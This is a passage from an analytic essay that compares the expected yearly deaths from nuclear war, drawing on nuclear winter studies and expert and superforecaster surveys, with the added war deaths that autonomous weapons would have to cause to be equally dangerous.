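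Scientists also disagree about how much soot would form and spread. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of human extinction, contrasts Xia's results with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies usually predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons usually doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their scientists' judgment, since severe cooling would make it harder to justify striking first. Scientists who favor disarmament could be biased in the other direction, so we can't tell who is right from where they work.

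In June 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research. Ross reports that the committee found studies broadly agree that large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagree on how much soot would get there. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the uncertainty is greatest about the fires, their smoke and how people would respond, and it accumulates from each step to the next. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the academies also recommended focusing less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

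Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still puts direct deaths at tens to hundreds of millions and cites Xia's range of 260 million to 5.3 billion people short of food. It also estimates that changes in ultraviolet radiation could cause more than 75,000 further deaths in some scenarios, far fewer than the other figures.

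Even without nuclear winter, the direct deaths from nuclear war would far exceed those from any robot attack that seems possible today. An attacker would need 360 million drones that each killed one person to match the largest war in the table. Nuclear weapons are therefore much more dangerous when judged by the worst single event.

### An illustrative calculation

The worst case matters less if it is very unlikely. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045 (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of the American public answered 10 percent.

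As an illustration, take the experts' 5 percent and spread it over 20 years, which gives a chance of about 0.25 percent a year. Multiplying this by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year:

- If a nuclear war kills 10 million people, 0.25 percent of 10 million is 25,000 a year.
- If it kills 5 billion, 0.25 percent of 5 billion is 12.5 million a year.

These are averages over a very long time. In almost every actual year the number would be zero.

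Robots would have to cause that many additional war deaths to be equally dangerous in this sense. *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala University program that keeps a leading count of the world's war deaths, reports that organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Robots would have to increase this total by about a tenth to match the smaller nuclear figure, or add about 51 times the total to match the larger one. The larger increase would be roughly the average yearly toll of the Second World War, repeated every year.

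An increase of a tenth is not hard to imagine. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that deaths rose from 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025, mostly because of violence in Sudan. That rise of 57,600 is more than twice what robots would have to add.

However, 10 million deaths was the minimum in the forecasters' question, and 5 billion is close to the highest published estimate. A better calculation needs a separate probability for very large wars. Williams and colleagues list results from a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked how likely nuclear weapons were to reduce the human population by at least 10 percent, or about 800 million people. The table uses the tournament's forecasts for 2050, converted to yearly probabilities.

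| Forecast | Chance per year | Minimum deaths | Expected deaths per year | Compared with war deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | 10 million | 5,000 | 2% |
| Experts, 2024 | 0.25% | 10 million | 25,000 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.063% | 800 million | about 500,000 | 2 times |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.12% | 800 million | about 960,000 | 4 times |

Based on the 2022 forecasts, robots would have to cause additional deaths equal to at least two to four times the current total. The true figure would be higher, because some of these wars would kill more than the minimum.

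The forecasts are unreliable. In 2022, superforecasters gave a higher yearly chance of a war that kills 800 million people than superforecasters in 2024 gave of a war that kills at least 10 million. The two estimates cannot both be right, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills at least 10 million. The 2022 group answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which may have made them more pessimistic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an even wider disagreement among eight forecasters with excellent records. In March 2022, they estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London during the next month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

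The worst wars account for most of the expected deaths even if they are rare. If nine out of ten nuclear wars killed 10 million people each and the tenth killed 5 billion, the average would be 509 million deaths, and about 98 percent of the expected deaths would come from the tenth war. Two people who agreed on the chance of nuclear war could therefore disagree enormously about its expected deaths if only one of them accepted the theory of nuclear winter.

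### How many more wars robots would have to cause

Nobody seems to have published comparable forecasts for autonomous weapons, so we have to start with a number of deaths and calculate how much more common wars would have to become to cause them. If wars stayed as deadly as those of 2025, they would have to become about 10 percent more common to add 25,000 deaths a year, and about three times as common to add 500,000. The survey experiments on drones found effects on public support far too small to suggest a tripling, but they could not measure everything that makes governments go to war.

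A few enormous swarm attacks could also make up the difference. If each attack killed 100,000 people, it would take one every four years to average 25,000 deaths a year, and 125 every year to average 12.5 million.

Robots might also save lives, as Arkin hopes. If they made each war a quarter less deadly, wars could become a third more common before total deaths rose. Russell doubts that robots would save lives. He calls the assumption that only one's own side will have the weapons the "sole ownership fallacy", because a soldier replaced by a robot is safe only until the enemy's robots arrive. He thinks human-piloted drones have probably raised casualties among soldiers in Ukraine. In his article for the World Economic Forum, he also accused the weapons' defenders of inconsistency. They say that well-trained soldiers break the rules so often that robots would do better, but they seem to assume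 that dictators and terrorists will program their robots to follow those rules.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Russell's side, because the largest nuclear estimates include deaths from famine, while Uppsala counts only people killed directly by violence. War also kills through hunger and disease. Counting those deaths would lower the number of additional wars required, though probably not enough to close a fiftyfold gap.

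Additional deaths from robots would support the claim about conscience only if human restraint would have prevented them. Uppsala University counted about 76,500 deaths in 2025 from one-sided violence, mainly attacks on civilians, the most since 1994. The increase came mainly from massacres after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher, in Sudan. Those fighters showed so little restraint that replacing them with robots could not have removed much.

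The number of additional wars matters much less if robots also make a nuclear war more likely. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people, raising its yearly chance from 0.25 to 0.275 percent would add 1.25 million expected deaths a year. That is about five times as many people as organized violence killed in 2025.
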